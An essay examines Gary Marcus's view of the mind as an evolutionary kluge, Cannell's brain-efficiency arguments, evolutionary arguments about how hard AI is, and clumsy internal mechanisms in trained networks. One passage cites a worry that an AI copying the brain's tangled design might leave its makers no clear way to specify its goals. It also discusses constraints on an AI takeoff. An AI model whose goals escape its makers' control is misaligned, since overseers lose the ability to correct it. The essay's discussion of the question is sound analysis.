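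Cannell's treatment of cooling also drew objections. He calculated that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its width, with the same power, would reach about 900°C, and inferred that the brain can't be much smaller than it is. But he used the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and moving air or liquid cools chips. Cannell replied that he had only wanted to show how shrinking concentrates heat. Halving a brain's width cuts its surface to a quarter, but it cuts the heat from the wires only by half and doesn't reduce the heat from the synapses. That seems right, and it explains why an animal's brain should not be tiny. But a data centre can pump cold liquid past its chips or spread them over a larger building.

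Gietelink Oldenziel announced the result that July in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and a fourth contestant, Ege Erdil, each received $150, some of it from Cannell himself. The prizes were for new technical arguments, and Gietelink Oldenziel, the judge, called himself a layman, so the result does not settle the physics. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but after the contest he was "much more skeptical" of it. He now thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

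The brain may well be near-optimal for performing many low-precision operations per joule, given a 10-watt supply and slow, warm, heat-producing parts. But the contest gave little reason to think that machines without those constraints must meet the same limit.

### Efficient hardware can run a clumsy mind

Marcus could still be right that the mind is a kluge even if Cannell were entirely right about the brain's energy use. Cannell measures hardware efficiency, meaning how much energy each basic operation takes. Software efficiency is how well those operations serve the task, and a machine can have either kind of efficiency without the other.

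A chip searching for one name in an unordered list of a million will check about 500,000 names on average. If the list is alphabetical, the chip can start in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20 checks. Each check uses the same energy in both cases, so measuring the energy per check would not reveal that the unordered list takes 25,000 times as many checks.

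In a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell sets aside the efficiency of the learned methods people use to think about physics or investments. Those methods are close to what Marcus writes about. A brain could use very little energy on each synaptic signal and still recall the wrong morning when someone tries to remember where they left the car keys. Another footnote concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Most people need pencil and paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, even though the brain, by Cannell's count, performs at least 10¹⁴ multiplications a second.

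Cannell also argues that the brain's software is efficient, though he calls this case "softer and less quantitative" than his case for its hardware. He points out that people recognise what they see within 100 milliseconds to a second, which allows only a dozen to a hundred steps of neural processing, so the brain's visual circuits must be close to the shortest that would work. In the discussion under the prize announcement, he added that the process that optimised the brain's hardware had just as long to optimise its wiring and learning methods. The argument about vision is good, but it concerns an ability that animals have had for hundreds of millions of years. Marcus's complaints are mostly about deliberate reasoning and language, which are much newer.

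### Machines can use more power

A limit on energy efficiency does not limit what a machine can do. One of the first comments on *Brain Efficiency* compared birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly a long way per calorie, but an aeroplane burning cheap fuel gets from New York to London sooner. Likewise, a machine can waste most of its energy and still outperform a brain if its owner will pay for the electricity.

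Cannell's own numbers suggest that many owners would be willing to pay for more power than the brain uses. He estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, could support 1,000 brain-sized agents on a megawatt. That is a kilowatt each, or 100 times the brain's power, and he put electricity and cooling at $2,000 a year per agent. Byrnes argued in the comments on the prize announcement that even if a machine with human abilities used 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would cost less than paying a person his local minimum wage. Cannell agreed that energy would probably not hold back the first such machines. It would limit their number, because the world's entire power supply, which he put at less than 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. That would constrain a takeoff, but it doesn't limit how capable any one machine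 can be.

The forecast also overlooks gains that don't come from better chips. Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* expected the first human-level systems to run on large, wasteful banks of processors, and then to improve through better code, more training or more processors. The commenter thought designing and manufacturing new chips would be the slowest route. Cannell replied that he too thought what was missing was knowledge of algorithms, since about 1,000 processors would already be powerful enough. He could be right that hardware gains are running out, but his conclusion about takeoff follows only if the other sources of improvement are running out too.

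### When people can improve on evolution

An engineer can't tell which of the brain's features are worth copying just from knowing that it is efficient or clumsy. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a test that helps: if a change would be an improvement, why haven't we evolved it already? They were writing about drugs and genetic changes that might improve people, but the question applies to any design that is supposed to outperform a product of evolution.

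They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs.** Evolution struck a balance that suited ancestral conditions, and conditions are now different.
- **Different goals.** Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people also want other things, such as happiness or mathematical ability.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution could not produce the design, or had not yet had time to.

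If none of these fits, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback.

Human brain size was limited mostly by trade-offs that have since changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. Our ancestors were often short of food, and a baby's head had to fit through a birth canal constrained by upright walking. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have loosened both limits for people, and neither ever applied to machines. Building something larger than a brain therefore doesn't require a better design process than evolution. It is less clear how much the extra size would help, since Bostrom and Sandberg report a correlation of only about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans.

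Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while computer chips run at around a billion cycles a second. Cannell thinks the slowness saves energy, since a brain running at a million cycles a second would need about 10 kilowatts and one running at a billion would need 10 megawatts. No animal could eat enough to supply that, but a power station can, so the trade-off between speed and energy is different for AI. Another explanation is that living things build with proteins in water. Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution probably could never have made a fast silicon chip, however useful one might have been.

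The kluge argument is a narrower version of the third answer, in which living tissue could have formed the better design but the lineage was stuck on a local peak. Being unable to make silicon therefore doesn't count as a kluge. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the human appendix, which easily becomes infected and which our ancestors would probably have been better off without. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so selection works against the gradual changes that would remove it, whereas a surgeon can take it out in one step.

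Marcus has no comparable evidence about the stages between our memory and postal-code memory, in which each item has an address. The other two answers are also plausible. Exact recall of names and passwords may matter much more to us than it did to our ancestors' survival, and addressable memory might have used too much energy. In a computer, data has to travel between the memory and the processor, whereas a synapse stores and uses its connection strength in the same place. Cannell calculates that a graphics processor would use 300 kilowatts just to read every connection of a brain-sized network from its separate memory 100 times a second.

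That figure is for reading everything at once, and looking up where the keys are would take only a tiny fraction of it. The brain might therefore have been able to support a small addressable store alongside the memory we have, which is consistent with Marcus's explanation but doesn't confirm it. Engineers don't need to know which answer is correct, since computers already have addressable memory and the electricity to run it.

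## Would machine minds escape the flaws of ours?

Engineers can use materials and power that evolution could not, but that doesn't tell us how hard it is to build a mind. Some writers have tried to judge the difficulty from evolution's success. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

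Chalmers admitted that the argument fails if evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why our existence is poor evidence that such luck wasn't needed. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life. Everyone who wonders about this will still live on a planet where it evolved, just as they would if it evolved on all of them. This is an observation selection effect, in which we have the evidence only because we exist to observe it.

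How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers. They all find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that was easy or hard, so its evolution on Earth isn't evidence for either. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on every planet with life rather than one in a million, there are a million times as many observers, so your existence multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by a million.

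This rule would let you conclude a great deal about biology without examining any fossils. It would also make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave that idea any chance above zero. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that would count under the first assumption alone.

Some animals became clever independently of us. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved complex learning and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence on separate branches. We could exist even if none of these animals were intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system was probably not very hard. But they all inherited neurons from the same ancestor as us, so the evolution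 of neurons may still have taken extraordinary luck, and only our lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a given time rises with the *n*th power of that time, so if there were many hard steps, the few planets that complete them should do so very near the end of their habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have another 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets, or (4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷, would have finished as early as ours did. With 100, the figure would be about three in ten billion. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom think that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

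This fits fairly well with Marcus's view that language was recently assembled from reused parts. A brain could accumulate hundreds of such patches without unusual luck, as long as each one could evolve easily.

Even if intelligence evolved easily, repeating the process on a computer would be hard. Shulman and Bostrom use a deliberately high figure of 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects and the rest in other animals. With a very simple model that takes 1,000 operations a second for each neuron, simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take about 10³⁷ operations a second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, while the best supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. They expected shortcuts to reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but could not say how many. AI developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of human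 writing. The abilities of those networks are now better evidence of how hard it is to build intelligence than anything in the fossil record.

### A collection of patches or a general learner

If Marcus is right that the brain is a kluge, it should be fairly easy to surpass. Chalmers considered the objection that humans might be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He found this implausible, but Marcus thinks something like it is true. Even so, an engineer can start from a different design, which an evolving lineage can't do.

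If the mind is a kluge, human-level AI could also be harder to build. There may be no single principle of intelligence to discover if our abilities come from hundreds of special-purpose patches, and engineers would have to find a substitute for each patch that matters.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon draw a different warning from Marcus in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). Engineers who copied the brain's design would also copy its "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for code too tangled to follow. Such an AI might have no clear place for its makers to specify its goals. This worry is about control, and it would apply however capable the machine was. Muehlhauser and Salamon also argue that humans are unlikely to be near the ceiling of intelligence, but they base this on the advantages of computers, such as speed and ease of copying, rather than on Marcus. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial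 Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives a similar list and includes people's faulty heuristics as a further handicap.

Jacob Cannell, whose estimate of the brain's energy efficiency started the prize contest, rejects the picture of the mind as a collection of patches. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he argues that evolution supplied a general learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that nearly everything else is learned. The genome holds far too little information to specify a large brain connection by connection.

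His best evidence comes from cases where a brain area takes on a new function. When researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part learned to process images, though less well than the usual area does. Some blind people have learned to find their way by listening to the echoes of clicks, using mainly cortex that normally handles vision.

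On this view, most biases exist because people have not had the time or motivation to learn better ways of thinking. The practical advice at the end of *Kluge* would then be the main remedy. But Cannell's theory barely affects Marcus's main example, which is memory. Cannell describes the hippocampus, which stores new memories, as something like a database that recalls whole scenes from parts of them. This is cue-driven memory, and in his account it is built in, so even a general learner could have a clumsy memory.

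Sotala disagreed with Cannell, arguing that specialised modules are much more effective than general ones because a general problem has too many possible solutions to search. AI's development since then has mostly supported Cannell's view. Developers now use much the same training methods for language, programming and mathematics, which shows that a general learner can acquire a wide range of abilities. This success is weaker evidence about the brain, which may have acquired similar abilities in a different way.

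### What Marcus expects of machines

Marcus does not think AI should imitate the human mind. In *AI versus the clumsy human mind*, a blog post written after his 2023 podcast *Humans versus Machines*, he calls the human mind "pretty flawed" and says more impressive minds might exist someday. We already have eight billion human minds, he writes, and AI should supplement them where they are weak, as calculators and databases do. His model is the computer in *Star Trek*, which combines encyclopaedic knowledge with sound reasoning and never makes things up.

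Marcus wrote a book about human error, but he also says that humans are smarter than machines. He reconciles the two by arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. People have unreliable memories, weak self-control and a tendency to confirmation bias, but he thought they were much better than the AI of the time at understanding scenes, moving through space, interpreting language, thinking flexibly and maintaining a model of the world. Without such a model, he argued, no amount of memory or computing power will make a machine reason reliably.

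He had made that last point before, in a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander about GPT-3, an early language model. Alexander had pointed out that OpenAI's updates quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In a reply quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the model was now more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think the updates had fixed its underlying lack of a world model. His claim is hard to test unless he says what, other than better answers, would count as evidence of a world model.

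By late 2026, at least one part of the claim looked wrong. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities who maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof.

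Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and said that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge himself gave Claude more of the credit, according to Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*. Whoever deserves more credit, Claude produced long chains of correct reasoning on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. Marcus can point out that a separate program checked the steps. In his earlier post he had predicted that advanced AI would need different kinds of algorithm working together, and a language model paired with a proof checker is a good example. But in defending his approach to AI this way, he would concede that machines can now reason reliably in mathematics.

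Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and was "hardly elegant". It was a kluge in his sense of the word. By 25 November a shorter version had appeared, with 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17 million, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician can discard a clumsy proof once there is a better one, but evolution can't replace a spine this way because a lineage has to stay alive through every change.

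Marcus's doubts about how well machines understand scenes have held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to about 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

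Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Still, occasional failures matter to someone who relies on a model to read a thousand images, and the errors are concentrated in an ability on Marcus's list.

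Jason Collins thinks Marcus judges machines as unfairly as he judges people. In *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, Collins writes that *Kluge* helped him understand Marcus's criticism of AI. Marcus believes computers can be perfect, with exact memory and the same output every time, so he sees a language model's hallucinations, the false statements it presents as fact, as plain failures. Collins asks whether some of them might be an inevitable result of learning. A network that only memorises its examples is useless on new ones, and the ability to generalise beyond those examples may also lead to errors.

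Marcus has a better reply here than he had about human memory, because a language model can consult a database. Exact recall is therefore a realistic alternative for a machine, though it may never have been one for an animal. But a database only helps with questions whose answers someone has stored. For other questions, Marcus would have to show that a system can generalise as well as a language model does without making things up, and the *Star Trek* computer is not evidence of this because it is fictional.

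### Kluges in trained networks

Trained networks resemble evolved brains in that nobody designs their inner workings. Developers train most of them by gradient descent, which calculates whether making each connection slightly stronger would increase or reduce the network's error, then adjusts all the connections a little in the direction that reduces it. Like natural selection, this method proceeds by small steps, without comparing all the possible designs.

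Gradient descent is much less likely than natural selection to get stuck, however. Selection can act only once a useful variant appears, while gradient descent calculates which changes to make. A network with billions of connections can also change in billions of ways, any of which may improve it. Researchers once feared that networks would often get stuck at poor solutions, but Cannell reported in 2015 that this had turned out not to be the main problem.

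Yet a network can perform well and still be a mess inside, since training usually rewards correct outputs, however the network arrives at them. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found an example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which examined how language models do simple sums. They altered the activity of individual parts of a model to see which ones affected its answers. The model relied on a small share of its neurons, each of which responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, rather than on the procedure children learn at school or on memorisation alone. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost answers between 150 and 180, and another those that end in 8. No single neuron is enough, but together they usually pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

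This mechanism is a kluge by Marcus's definition. It also meets the standard that most of his human examples fail, because we know that computers can run a better design, column subtraction, which is exact for numbers of any length. A model can avoid the problem by writing out the steps or using a calculator, as people do, but it still has the clumsy mechanism.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared the two ways of building a network in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They took small networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. One of these networks draws a skull, and they used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical, but the networks were organised differently inside. In the bred network,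 changing a single connection could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that it splits up things that belong together and mixes things that should be separate.

This result counts against blaming clumsy design on selection itself, since here selection produced the tidier design. Picbreeder's visitors kept whatever looked interesting rather than aiming for a skull. The network acquired features such as symmetry early, and later changes built on them. Earlier steps limited later ones, as in Marcus's argument, but in this case they helped. The experiment used tiny networks that each draw one picture, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that large language models have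 the same fault. If they do, Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry about spaghetti code would also apply to machines not copied from a brain.

Language models also make some recognisably human errors. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, one of the psychologists behind resource rationality, gave moral dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of Americans. Omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting, was stronger in the models than in the people. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when a question was reworded to ask about the opposite choice. The people did not show this bias. It is a framing effect like those in *Kluge*, but it has a different cause.

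The researchers compared models before and after fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and concluded that the biases probably came from fine-tuning rather than from human writing. This somewhat resembles Marcus's account of the brain, in which problems arise where a newer system meets an older one. But developers can keep a copy of the earlier model and repeat the later stage in another way, whereas evolution could only modify existing animals.
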